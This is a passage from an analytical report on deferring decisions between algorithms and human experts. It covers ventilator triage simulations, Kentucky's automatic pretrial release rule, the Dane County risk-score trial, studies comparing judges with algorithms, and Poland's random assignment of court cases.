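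Li and colleagues then lowered the cut-offs separately for each group. This nearly removed the differences and raised average sensitivity from 53% to 96%, but it also produced more false positives. These are a much bigger problem in a surge, because flagging more people helps only if there are staff and beds for them. Otherwise somebody still has to choose among the people flagged. A hospital with a fixed number of places could make the shares equal only by giving some of one group's places to another, which is a harder choice than Li and colleagues had to make.

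### Ventilators at Montefiore

*Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage* (Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues, 2021) is the most detailed test of a triage rule. It used the records of 807 COVID-19 patients who went on ventilators at Montefiore hospitals in the Bronx between March and May 2020, 543 of whom died. The hospitals never ran out of ventilators, so nobody had to apply a triage rule, and the study simulates what would have happened with fewer ventilators.

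New York State's 2015 guidelines rank patients by a score for how badly their organs are failing. Staff would apply them when a patient first needs a ventilator, and again after 48 and 120 hours. A patient with low priority gets no ventilator or loses the one they have, and a patient with medium priority may lose theirs to someone with high priority. Grand-Clément and colleagues used machine learning to find a better rule that staff could follow from a sheet of paper. Their rule gives low priority to patients who score 11 or more at first, or 10 or more at a later check. They ran a simulation that drew patients at random from the hospital records, gave out ventilators in order of arrival until none were left, and then applied the triage rule. They assumed that 99% of patients denied a ventilator would die.

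| Rule, with 180 ventilators | Simulated deaths | Deaths above the actual 543 |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 585.3 | 42.3 |
| New York guidelines | 582.9 | 39.9 |
| New rule on a sheet of paper | 574.1 | 31.1 |
| Best rule without the need for simplicity | 568.5 | 25.5 |

The state's guidelines saved only two or three more lives than first come, first served. The new rule saved about nine more than the guidelines. But the comparison favours the new rule, because Grand-Clément and colleagues tested it on the same patients they fitted it to, whereas the state's guidelines predate the disease. The finding about the guidelines is more reliable. Among the patients whom doctors following the guidelines would have refused a ventilator at the outset, more than 40% had survived, compared with 33% of all patients. Choosing at random would have done better at that stage. The guidelines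 did better after 48 hours, when doctors could see how patients were responding.

Adding the patient's age to the new rule led to more deaths, mainly because more people were refused ventilators. Adding other illnesses, such as diabetes, made little difference to the number of deaths and would have counted against people from poor neighbourhoods, where those illnesses are more common.

### The argument from emergency

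In *How machine learning could be used in clinical practice during an epidemic* (May 2020), Verdonk, Verdonk and Dreyfus argued that doctors in saturated intensive care units needed software to help them judge patients' risk. A stronger version of the argument would let the software decide. A specialist's answer may be better than the machine's, but a patient could die waiting for it. In the worked example, the specialist's advantage on a hard scan is 0.18 of an error. If each day of waiting does as much harm as 0.02 of an error, a nine-day wait cancels that advantage, and with any longer wait the patient is better off with the machine's immediate answer.

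This reasoning is sound, but it requires knowing the machine's error rate, which nobody does early in a pandemic, as the reviews of COVID-19 models showed. The machine also has to do better than anything else a hospital could do quickly, such as having a nurse apply a short checklist. And the argument is much weaker for decisions that staff can't reverse. If a program sends home a patient with mild symptoms, a nurse can call her the next day and correct most mistakes, but wrongly refusing her a ventilator can't be undone. The Montefiore results suggest that a hasty first decision about ventilators may be little better than chance, so it may be worth giving patients a ventilator for 48 hours to learn who is improving.

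A lower standard may also outlast the emergency. *Validation of a pre-established triage protocol for critically ill patients* says machine learning has the advantage that triage thresholds could adapt quickly to the resources available. But those resources depend partly on managers' decisions. A hospital that gets through a surge with fewer specialist readings may leave posts empty afterwards, making the shortage that justified the lower threshold permanent. English dermatology is short of specialists even without a surge, so a threshold lowered "while specialists are scarce" could stay low indefinitely. The lack of specialist readings would also make it harder to argue for restoring the earlier threshold. This risk is plausible, but it is not a documented result of the COVID-19 triage tools, most of which were never used to make decisions.

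A hospital could keep an emergency threshold from becoming permanent by writing down both its ordinary and emergency referral thresholds before a surge begins. The emergency threshold should apply only while the wait for a specialist exceeds a stated limit, and should lapse on a fixed date unless someone outside the department renews it. Without that date, the emergency threshold could stay in force indefinitely at a hospital that had cut its staff, because waits would remain long. Courts would need similar limits on emergency rules such as Kentucky's pandemic release orders.

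During the surge, specialists should also keep reading a few randomly chosen cases. Each reading takes time from a patient who needs it, but without them nobody will know how the emergency threshold performed. After the surge, specialists should review the cases they would normally have received. In the example, re-reading the 60 hard scans left to the machine would reduce the errors on them from 18 to about 7, and some of the affected patients could still be treated.

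## Release from jail without a judge: Kentucky

Kentucky's courts have an arrangement much like DERM's autonomous discharge. Since 2013, court staff have released some defendants from jail without asking a judge, based on the criminal charge and a risk score. The decision concerns bail, the terms on which a defendant may go home before trial. Those terms are supposed to be no stricter than necessary to bring the defendant back to court and protect the public.

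Kentucky judges mostly choose among three kinds of bail.

- **Release on recognizance.** The defendant signs a promise to return and pays nothing.
- **Unsecured bail.** He goes home without paying, but the court can demand a set sum if he breaks his promise.
- **Money bail.** He stays in jail until he or someone else pays, and gets the money back if he keeps to the terms.

Judges refuse bail in only about 1.8% of cases, so a defendant held in jail before trial is usually there because he hasn't paid it. He can't use bail bond companies, because Kentucky outlawed them in 1976.

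### The checklist and the routing rule

The risk score comes from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a weighted checklist of nine facts. Staff look these up in the defendant's record and add fixed points for each. Eight of the facts produce two scores, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. These eight are whether he is under 23, whether he already had a charge pending, any earlier convictions for misdemeanours, felonies or violent crimes, any earlier sentence to jail or prison, and any missed court dates, with recent ones counted separately from older ones. The ninth, whether the present charge is violent, goes into a separate warning flag.

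The PSA resembles the fixed confidence cut-off that research on deferral started with, combined with a list of charges. It isn't a learned deferral rule, because nobody trained it on judges' mistakes.

Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, sets out the rule that applied across the state from January 2017. A pretrial officer released the defendant on recognizance if the case passed three tests:

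1. It was an ordinary new arrest, and not, for example, an arrest for breaking the terms of an earlier release.
2. Every charge was a non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanour, with some exceptions such as violating a protective order.
3. The two PSA scores, added together on a scale from 2 to 12, came to less than 8.

The man arrested for a minor theft at the start of this report would go home if he scored 7, but the officer would call a judge if he scored 8. The officer would also call a judge about a man arrested for violating a protective order, even if he had the lowest possible score. In Albright's data, 75% of cases had a low enough score, but only 34% had eligible charges, and 21% passed all three tests. The list of charges, which the state's supreme court wrote, ruled out release without a judge in far more cases than the score did.

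An officer who has doubts about releasing an eligible defendant can ask a senior official for permission to take the case to a judge. The supreme court added this option in December 2016. The judge usually hears about the case by phone and decides within minutes, without a prosecutor taking part. According to Darcy's *Kentucky Pretrial Services Overview*, the judge receives the police citation, the criminal history, the risk scores and a recommendation. Staff must call within 24 hours of booking, but if no judge answers in that time, the defendant waits while they try again.

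### From county pilots to a statewide rule

The supreme court began with a pilot in a few counties in September 2013, and each county had its own conditions for release. A court order in November 2015 made the conditions uniform. About 80 of the state's 120 counties joined during 2016, and the last 17 joined when the programme became mandatory in January 2017. From December 2017, eligibility depended on the two PSA scores separately instead of their sum.

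Release without a judge expanded much further during the pandemic, because crowded jails could spread the virus. The Supreme Court of Kentucky's *Kentucky Court of Justice Emergency Release Schedule for Pretrial Defendants* (2020), issued on 14 April, added many non-violent class D felonies, the least serious class. Defendants with a high score for new crime still went to a judge, but those with a high score only for missing court now went home on condition that they report to Pretrial Services by phone. For anyone not released under the schedule, staff had to give a judge the assessment within 12 hours of arrest.

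The court narrowed the order twice. Nine days later, it limited the order to new arrests and excluded probation violations and escapes (Kentucky Court of Justice, *Supreme Court amends emergency release schedule*, 2020). Under a 2021 amendment, defendants at high risk of missing court would again go to a judge, as would those facing class D drug charges whose risk was moderate or high (Minton, *Supreme Court releases order amending emergency release schedule*, 2021). The first order was due to expire on 31 May 2020, but the court was still amending a later version in August 2021.

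The programme is now called the Pre-Arraignment Release Protocol. Kentucky Pretrial Services says it covers low- to moderate-risk people charged with non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanours "and certain Class D felonies". The 2017 rule covered no felonies, so part of the emergency expansion seems to have become permanent. The same could happen to a hospital's emergency threshold.

The year 2020 is a poor one to learn from, and the years before the pandemic allow a much better comparison. Spalding (2021), in *New Data Helps Pave the Way for Bail Reform in Kentucky*, argued that the pandemic releases supplied the evidence on public safety that earlier attempts at reform had lacked, but conditions that year were unusual. Pretrial staff did 127,652 interviews, down from 167,705 in 2019, according to Darcy's *Pretrial Services Overview*, so police were probably arresting fewer people and perhaps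 different ones. Arnold Ventures' *Emptier Jails and Quicker Release* reports that the courts at first held only emergency hearings for people already in custody, so there were also fewer hearings to miss.

### What automatic release changed

Albright compared eligible and ineligible defendants in the same county, from six quarters before the county adopted automatic release to three quarters after. A change in local policing or in the courts should affect both groups, so the programme is the likely cause of a shift in only one group's outcomes. In counties that joined in January 2017, release on recognizance rose from about 20% to 90% of eligible cases and barely changed for ineligible cases. The main estimates use 136,917 cases from 99 counties, excluding the 21 counties that had started earlier under their own rules.

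| Outcome for eligible defendants | Before | Estimated change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Released on recognizance | 19.8% | +50.5 |
| Given money bail | 32.9% | −20.6 |
| Released within a day | 76.6% | +13.7 |
| Missed a court date | 10.7% | +3.3 |
| Rearrested before the case ended | 8.4% | +0.7 |

The average time in jail fell by 42%, from about 49 hours to 28. Across all eligible defendants, the programme reduced detention by about 25 years annually and led to roughly 360 more missed court dates, or 26 fewer days in jail for each extra missed date. The 95% confidence interval for the change in rearrests runs from −0.3 to +1.7 percentage points, so the programme may have had no effect on rearrests, or it may have raised the rate from 8.4% to about 10%.

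These averages cover all eligible defendants, but the programme changed the bail terms for only about 50.5% of them. Dividing 3.3 by 0.505 gives the share of that group who missed court because of the change, about 6.5%. Stricter bail would have made no difference to whether the other 93.5% of the group turned up.

Before the programme, some counties had relied on money bail for these defendants and others on unsecured bail. Albright used this difference to estimate the effect of dropping each kind, assuming the effects were similar across counties. Dropping money bail raised the share of defendants released within a day by 47 percentage points, although bail was usually only a few hundred dollars. It also raised the share who missed court by about 12 points and the share who were rearrested by 4.6 points, though the rearrest estimate is not statistically significant at the 5% level. Dropping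 unsecured bail had almost no effect on missed court dates or rearrests, probably because defendants doubted that the court would collect the money.

About 12% of the people spared unsecured bail also got out within a day when they otherwise would not have. Unsecured bail requires no payment before release, so they probably got out sooner because they no longer had to wait for a judge. Most of the other effects came from the more lenient terms, and missed court dates would presumably have risen as much if a judge had released the same people on recognizance. The study is therefore good evidence about a lenient rule that officials had to follow, but it doesn't show that the PSA predicts behaviour better than judges do.

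The court records did not show who had been eligible, so Albright inferred it from charges, scores and types of arrest. Some of these classifications must be wrong, since about a quarter of the supposedly eligible cases still had bail conditions after the programme began, in some cases probably because a judge had already set an amount in the arrest warrant. Such errors tend to make the estimated effects too small, so the effects on people who really were eligible, good and bad, were probably larger. Albright also counted only rearrests within Kentucky, and followed each county for less than a year after it adopted the programme.

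Albright estimates that the state saved about $330,000 a year on jail and spent about $216,000 on extra hearings. The net saving of about $115,000 leaves out the cost of rearrests. If the estimated 79 extra rearrests a year are real, an average cost to the state of more than about $1,450 each would eliminate the saving. The net figure also leaves out what defendants lose by sitting in jail, such as a job. Sparing them those losses is a better argument for the programme than such a small saving.

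### People who still went to a judge

One aim of the programme was to free staff and judges for riskier cases. In the eye study, freeing doctors' time produced part of the gain, but there is no sign of a similar effect in Kentucky. Among ineligible defendants, judges gave money bail in 63% of cases before the programme and 61% after, and bail amounts and time in jail hardly changed. Judges' decisions may have improved in ways these figures don't capture, but each decision takes only a few minutes, and having slightly fewer phone calls is unlikely to make judges decide carefully.

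Judges did not become harsher either. That was a risk, because a judge who knows that the easy cases never reach her might think worse of any defendant whose case does.

Release for people who went before a judge depended heavily on money and place. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Pretrial Bills in 2022 Kentucky General Assembly Are a Mixed Bag* (2022) reports that in 2018 only 40% of all cases ended in release without financial conditions, and only 39% of cases with money bail ended in release before trial. The centre's *Disparate Justice* found that defendants paid in 17% of money-bail cases in Wolfe County and 99% in Hopkins County. The centre campaigns for bail reform, but its figures come from court records.

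### When judges could ignore the score

Kentucky had already tried giving judges a risk score as advice. A 2011 law told them to consider a risk assessment and to favour release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, but they could do otherwise if they gave a reason. Megan Stevenson's 2018 study *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* found that releases rose only slightly and that judges gradually returned to their old habits. Albright cites the study as evidence that judges often deviate from such recommendations.

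Judges showed the same reluctance in Albright's baseline figures, releasing on recognizance only 19.8% of eligible defendants, who faced minor charges and had low or moderate scores. The rate rose by 50 percentage points when the same kind of score decided release, compared with 11 points under another bail reform Albright cites, which left officials their discretion. When Illinois abolished money bail in 2023, it likewise wrote binding rules rather than trust judges to use detention sparingly.

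Judges have a reason to be cautious about releasing defendants, because newspapers may name the judge if a released defendant commits a crime, while nobody finds out when a detention was needless.

The judges did have some ability to tell who would come to court, though. Albright estimates that the defendants whom judges had released on recognizance before the programme missed court 10.5% of the time, compared with 19.7% for those released that way only because of the programme. Both groups had passed the same three tests, so the judges had noticed something that the tests missed. Automatic release ignored that information, but it can still be the better policy, because the judges were using what they knew to impose conditions on four eligible defendants in five, most of whom would have come to court without them. A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, was designed to test whether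 judges can put such knowledge to better use when the PSA merely advises them.

### A machine that may only release

A defendant's score and list of charges are enough to release him but not to keep him in jail. If he fails any of the three tests, a judge decides, and she may still release him. The principle is that a machine may decide a case alone only in the person's favour. A bill introduced in the Kentucky General Assembly divides decisions the same way. It would let a pretrial officer refer a defendant to the court, which would decide whether to add conditions or hold him for a detention hearing.

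DERM is a less clear example of this principle, because a wrong discharge harms the patient, while a wrong release in Kentucky mostly harms other people.

The principle largely addresses the fear that a computer will lock people up, but it is a weaker response to the complaint that a criminal record partly reflects where police patrol and whom they choose to arrest. An unfair record can't keep a defendant in jail by itself, but it can deprive him of an almost certain release. The judge who then decides sees the same record and a score calculated from it, so her review is not an independent check on the data.

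The programme narrowed the racial gap in money bail among eligible defendants. Black defendants in this group had been 10 percentage points more likely than white defendants to get money bail, and the gap fell to 2 points. The gap between unemployed and employed defendants fell from 8.4 points to 0.7. But 19.1% of Black defendants were eligible, compared with 21.5% of white defendants, because Black defendants were less likely to have eligible charges or low enough scores. The gaps among all defendants changed little because four in five were outside the programme.

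The principle does nothing to protect the public. The only mistake that a rule limited to releasing people can make by itself is to release someone dangerous, and the main protection against that is the list of charges. Albright's best estimate is 34 extra violent rearrests a year, or one for every 273 days in jail avoided, though the true number could be zero. Albright compares this with a survey in which the typical respondent thought three days in jail was as bad as being robbed. By that measure, the programme is easily worthwhile. But the survey asked people to imagine both things happening to themselves, and a voter who expects to be robbed but never arrested will weigh them differently. The figures also come from people facing minor charges, so they are no guide to the felonies that Kentucky added later.

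Release is not always good for the defendant either. If he misses his hearing, the court may issue a warrant for his arrest or charge him with contempt. The programme led to several hundred more missed hearings a year. Staff now text defendants before their court dates. These reminders cost far less than a night in jail, and Albright cites research showing that they improve attendance.

People just over the threshold have a different complaint. A defendant scores 8 if he is under 23, has missed court once in the past two years and has a misdemeanour conviction that led to a jail sentence. A man aged 23 or over with the same record would score lower and might be released without a judge reviewing his case. The younger man is no worse off than before the programme, when judges set everyone's bail, and Albright's figures give no sign that judges treated people like him more harshly afterwards.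 But he may be much worse off than the older man, especially in a county where few people can pay bail. Albright's study can't show whether 8 was the right threshold, because it compares everyone below the threshold with everyone ineligible, most of whom faced charges not on the list.

Any cut-off will separate people who are nearly alike, but the difference in how they are treated can be reduced. In April 2020, Kentucky released people at high risk of missing court and had them report by phone. Kentucky could release defendants just above the threshold on the same terms, which would not give the score any power to detain them.

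## Do judges know what a risk score misses?

Kentucky's rule sends a defendant with a high score to a judge, which helps only if she decides such cases better than the score would. She may well do so, because she can learn facts the score leaves out, such as that he has just found a job or that his sister will drive him to court. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) write the score's prediction as $f(X)$ and the judge's as $g(X,U,\varepsilon)$, where $X$ is the recorded facts, $U$ is the relevant facts that never reach the record, and $\varepsilon$ is noise, such as the judge's tiredness or her reaction to the defendant's manner. A judge improves on the score if she gains more from $U$ than she loses to noise and to careless use of $X$. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found mixed results in studies that compared judges with algorithms,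 and the comparison is unusually hard to make.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Court records show who came back only among the people whom judges released. Researchers call this gap selective labels.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. The judge releases the 60 who have a relative in the courtroom, and six of them (10%) miss their court date. She jails the other 40, of whom 16 (40%) would have missed theirs. A program trained on the court's records estimates that such defendants miss court 10% of the time, so it recommends releasing all 100, and 22 of them would then miss court. The 10% estimate would still appear accurate if the program were tested on the same records.

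Suppose instead that the judge chose the 40 on a whim, and only 10% of them would have missed court. The records would look the same, so we couldn't tell from them whether the judge was perceptive or arbitrary.

Courts also consider outcomes that the score doesn't predict. In Wisconsin, a judge may set bail only as high as needed to bring the defendant back to court, and must use other conditions to protect the public. A judge who sets low bail for a man with a high score for new crime may be obeying the law rather than misjudging the risk.

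### The trial in Dane County

The best evidence on judges and risk scores comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 and used the PSA, the same checklist as Kentucky. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) describes how it worked. At an arrestee's first hearing, a judicial officer called a commissioner chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no payment for release. In even-numbered cases, but not odd-numbered ones, the commissioner and both lawyers received a printout with the PSA scores and a recommendation. A local formula derived the recommendation from the scores and the county's own policies.

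Hearings usually lasted three to seven minutes. The commissioner could hear from the prosecutor about the incident, and from the defence about the arrestee's job, family and ties to the county. Of this information, the PSA uses only the charge. One commissioner, Jason Hanson, conducted the great majority of the hearings, so the trial mostly compares the score with his judgement.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) used 1,891 cases from the trial to compare decisions by the judge alone, by the judge with the printout, and by the recommendation alone. It measured errors separately for missed court dates, new arrests and new arrests for violence. Cash bail counted as a false positive if the arrestee would have avoided that outcome on a signature bond, and a signature bond counted as a false negative if the outcome followed.

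Selective labels hide the false positives, but the random assignment gets round this. Apart from chance, the two groups contain the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. Some of these people receive one (true negatives, $TN$) and the rest receive cash bail (false positives, $FP$). With 1 for the group with the printout and 0 for the group without,

$$FP_1+TN_1=FP_0+TN_0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad FP_1-FP_0=TN_0-TN_1.$$

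If the printout raises the number of people released without trouble by three in every 100 cases, it must have prevented three needless cash bails. The researchers can therefore measure the change in these false positives without knowing how many there were.

The recommendation alone never determined an arrestee's bail, so comparing its errors with the judge's requires another method. Those errors can differ only in cases where the judge's decision differs from the recommendation.

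| Decision | Without the printout | With the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, as recommended | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Signature bond, against a recommendation of cash bail | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Cash bail, against a recommendation of a signature bond | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| Cash bail, as recommended | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |

In the group without the printout, the records show how the 195 people in the second row behaved on a signature bond. Nobody knows how the 89 in the third row would have behaved on one, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the best and worst cases. These can be enough to show whether the judge or the recommendation made more errors. For example, about 5% of arrestees in the trial were arrested again for violence. If the same was true of the 195, cash bail would have been right for about 10 of them and needless for 185, so the recommendation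 would have made 175 more errors than the judge among them. Even if the judge was wrong about all 89 others, the recommendation would still have made 86 more errors overall.

### What the trial found

The judge agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when he had the printout, but his error rate did not change significantly. Following the recommendation alone would have led to more needless cash bail than the judge's decisions did. Its total error rate was clearly higher than the judge's for violent crime. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly better only if a needless cash bail counted at least 1.63 times as much as a missed date. The recommendation was not clearly better at any weight the researchers tried, from one-hundredth to 100. They also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and its decisions would also have led to more needless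 cash bail than the judge's.

The judge's advantage may come mostly from leniency, not from knowing what the score missed. Without the printout, he set cash bail in 25% of cases, while the recommendation was cash bail in 36%. Suppose about 5% of people would commit a violent crime on a signature bond. Releasing everybody, without using any information about them, would then be wrong in about 5% of cases, while the judge was wrong in at least 20%. If the county made the local formula more lenient, the recommendation might do better with the same scores. A study has to compare the judge and the recommendation at the same release rate to find out which is better at picking the right people to release.

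Two facts about the hearings weaken the comparison a little. The comparison assumes that an arrestee's behaviour doesn't depend on whether the judge saw the score, but the commissioner usually mentioned the score in open court. He also thought that experience with the PSA let him partly guess the scores in cases without a printout, which would make the two groups more alike. The 1,891 cases were about 40% of the trial, and the 2024 paper presents its results as an illustration of the method. Ben-Michael and colleagues reached the same conclusions from the interim data in the 2025 *PNAS* version.

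*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the full trial. Among arrestees with a high score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% received signature bonds with the printout and 58% without it. Yet 28% of all arrestees with the printout were accused of a new crime before their case ended, against 27% of those without. The printout made no significant difference to missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness either. Hanson, who called the PSA the best tool he had, had told the researchers he would be "astonished" by such a result.

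Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations, that the PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk arrestees well in Dane County and that bail rarely changed what people did. They estimate that only about 5% of arrestees would misbehave on a signature bond but not on low cash bail. If the printout changed the decision in roughly 6% of cases, and bail could deter 5% of those arrestees, the printout would have changed the outcome in about three cases per 1,000. A trial of this size could not detect an effect that small, even if every changed decision was an improvement.

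Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as correct for a man who would be arrested again on a signature bond, even if he would also be arrested again on cash bail. Given the 5% estimate, most of the cash bail decisions they count as correct may not have prevented a new arrest.

The researchers used the same data to look for a deferral rule specifying when the judge should simply follow the recommendation. With new arrests as the outcome, the best rule they found would follow the recommendation only for people with fairly high scores and a warning flag for violence, and leave everyone else to the judge. The guaranteed reduction in errors was only 0.4 percentage points. The recommendation for the people flagged would presumably be cash bail, so this rule would allow automated decisions against defendants, which Kentucky's rule does not.

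### The New York estimate

Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, were much more favourable to algorithms. They trained a machine-learning program on bail records from New York City and estimated that basing bail decisions on its predictions could greatly reduce crime without increasing the number of people jailed, or greatly reduce that number without increasing crime.

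They dealt with selective labels by using the differences between judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, and a stricter judge with similar cases releases 80. The program picks the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. The records show how the remaining 80 behaved, because she did release them. If fewer of them got into trouble than of the 80 whom the stricter judge released, the program chose the extra ten to jail better than the stricter judge did. The method depends on the two judges having similar defendants. The lenient judge also chose the first ten people to jail, so she may deserve some of the credit for a good result.

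This estimate and the Dane County results can both be right. Kleinberg and colleagues held the release rate constant, so their program could not do better or worse than the judges by jailing more people. They compared it with many judges, while the Dane County study had mostly one. They studied the choice between release and jail, whereas the choice in Dane County was between two kinds of bail, and some people given cash bail pay it and go home. Their result also comes from simulating a program that decides alone, so it doesn't predict what happens when a judge sees a score and can ignore it.

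The scores also differed, though this may matter less than it seems. The PSA's weights are fixed, while the New York program could learn complicated patterns from local records. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found mixed evidence that machine learning predicts crime better than older methods, perhaps because criminal records contain few such patterns. They cite a review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA, in which each tool had a 64% to 73% chance of ranking a person who got into trouble above one who didn't, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

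### Judges who overrule the score

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) compared judges' decisions with those of a risk score at equal release rates. They studied a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, where judges received a score with a recommendation and could overrule it. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that the judges overruled 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. The city assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the researchers could use the more lenient judges' cases to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. They could then work out what would have happened if the score alone had decided whom to release, at each judge's own release rate.

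Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the score. On average, their overrides raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. For nearly 70% of judges, the overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10% did better than the score. The pattern was similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates or only violent crime. The law in this city requires judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so the outcome the score predicts is a fairer measure of their decisions than it would be in most courts.

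The better and worse judges used the recorded facts in much the same way but differed in how they used everything else. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money, while the worse ones gave more to demographic facts such as race. After somebody on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, the worse judges were much more likely to jail other, low-risk defendants. In the notation above, the better judges were using $U$ and the worse ones were mostly adding $\varepsilon$. The Dane County commissioner may belong with the better judges, but nobody has tested him this way.

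An override can also reflect the judge's own interests. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote and returned to their usual rate soon afterwards, with little change in misconduct by defendants. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, and suggests that recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the judge. A judge who followed a recommendation to release presumably finds the decision easier to defend if the defendant then commits a crime. Judges' decisions are therefore an imperfect guide to what they believe about a defendant's risk.

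### Cases that look the same to the algorithm

A judge or doctor who makes more errors than an algorithm may still know something the algorithm misses. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for this. It groups cases that the algorithm cannot tell apart, then checks whether the expert's judgment still predicts the outcome within each group. The simplest way to form the groups is to put people with the same score together.

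The general version covers a whole class of programs. A group $S$ is indistinguishable if, for every program $f$ in the class,

$$|\mathrm{Cov}(f(X),Y\mid X\in S)|\le\alpha,$$

where $Y$ is the outcome and $\alpha$ is a small number. In words, none of the programs can predict who within the group will do better or worse. If the expert's judgment does predict it, she is contributing something that no program in the class could supply.

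Alur and colleagues applied the test to doctors' decisions about whether to admit 2,893 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or gut. A standard risk score, the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, adds up nine facts about each patient, and guidelines suggest a cut-off of 2 for admission. At most scores, including those on either side of the cut-off, patients whom doctors admitted were more likely to suffer serious harm than patients with the same score whom they did not admit. The doctors' decisions also added information to the predictions of every program that asks at most three questions in sequence.

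The test could not show that the doctors knew more than any possible program. Sorting the patients by all nine facts produced 669 groups, most with only a handful of people. A more complex program might find some of what the doctors noticed. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023), an earlier paper on the same idea, calls passing such a test a necessary condition for complementarity. Passing isn't sufficient, because a hospital still needs a way to use the doctor's knowledge without taking on her mistakes.

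Selective labels make the test much harder to run in a court, because only released defendants have the chance to miss court. A doctor who sends a patient home doesn't change how severe the bleeding was at the time. But released defendants all received the same decision from the judge, so that decision can't predict which of them will miss court. Kentucky's automatic releases came close to providing the missing data. The people whom judges would have released anyway missed court about half as often as the others. But scores in the programme ranged from 2 to 7, so the judges may just have recognised the lower-risk people from their records. A study would have to compare defendants with the same score to show that judges knew something the score missed.

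### When the score itself is wrong

People can also notice when a score is faulty. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a program has shown them a score from 1 to 20, based on government records about the family. For a time, a technical fault replaced some of the data with zeros, so staff saw wrong scores in some cases. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow the program's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

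A score counts as "wrong" here if it differs from the one the program should have shown, so the study doesn't show that staff would do better than a correct score. Staff had the caller's account and the underlying records, and could see when a score didn't fit them. Their ability to catch such errors is still a reason not to decide cases by score alone. If a similar fault erased earlier convictions from Kentucky's PSA scores, the scores would fall and more people would qualify for release without a judge. A pretrial officer might notice that a score didn't match the file, but only if the officer checked the file separately.

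### What a court would have to measure

None of these studies tested deferral. To claim that a deferral system achieves complementarity, a court would need to show that its judges do better than the score on the cases the system sends them, regardless of how they do across all cases.

Before looking at any results, the court should decide which errors count and how many missed hearings would justify a day in jail. Judges should write down their estimate of each defendant's risk before they see the score, and record it separately from their decision, so that researchers can tell a prediction from caution or a legal constraint. Researchers could then check whether, among defendants with the same score, the judges' estimates predict who returns to court.

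They would also need outcomes for people whom judges would have jailed. The court could take defendants who score just above the threshold for automatic release, randomly release some without a judge's decision, and send the rest to a judge as usual. The trial should exclude anyone whose release the court would consider too dangerous, so it would provide no evidence about the most serious cases. It should compare missed hearings, new crimes and days in jail, and evaluate the score and the judges at the same release rate.

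Such a trial would have to be large. If 18% of one group missed court and 15% of the other, researchers would need about 2,400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each group would be roughly the size of the whole Dane County trial, which took two and a half years. The trial would compare the score only with judges on average, and learning which judges do better than the score would take far more cases.

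## Assigning cases to judges: Poland's lottery and the case against matching by skill

Many courts assign cases by lot, or by a fixed rule such as alphabetical order, so that nobody can choose the judge. A deferral rule for several experts would instead send the hardest bail cases to the judges who decide bail best, which would seem sensible if a court could identify them.

A minister or court president who can pick the judge for an opposition politician's trial can influence the verdict without bribing or threatening anyone, as long as he knows how each judge tends to rule. A wealthy litigant with a friend in the court office could do the same. A lottery removes this power without requiring proof that anyone abused it, and it protects the judge who gets the case from the suspicion that someone chose her for it.

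A fixed rule needs no computer, but people can predict it. If each new case goes to the next judge in alphabetical order, a lawyer who tracks the list can wait to file until a favourable judge's turn comes up.

### How the Polish draw works

Poland's ordinary courts have used the Ministry of Justice's lottery program, SLPS, since January 2018. The ministry's description of the version it installed in June 2025, gov.pl's *Dokumentacja analityczna* (2025), sets out these steps:

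1. In each division of a court, the program takes the waiting cases of one category, such as a type of civil claim, in random order.
2. For each case, it lists the judges who hear that category. It removes anyone with a bar on hearing the case, anyone on leave for more than three working days, and anyone whom the court has switched off with an "exclude from the draw" slider.
3. It ranks the remaining judges by their current load in that category. The half with the lightest loads enter the draw, up to a maximum of four.
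4. A hardware random number generator picks one of them as the reporting judge, who has charge of the case.
5. The program adds the cost of the case to that judge's load.

The cost is

$$\text{cost}=w\times\frac{252}{252-d}\times\frac{1}{s},$$

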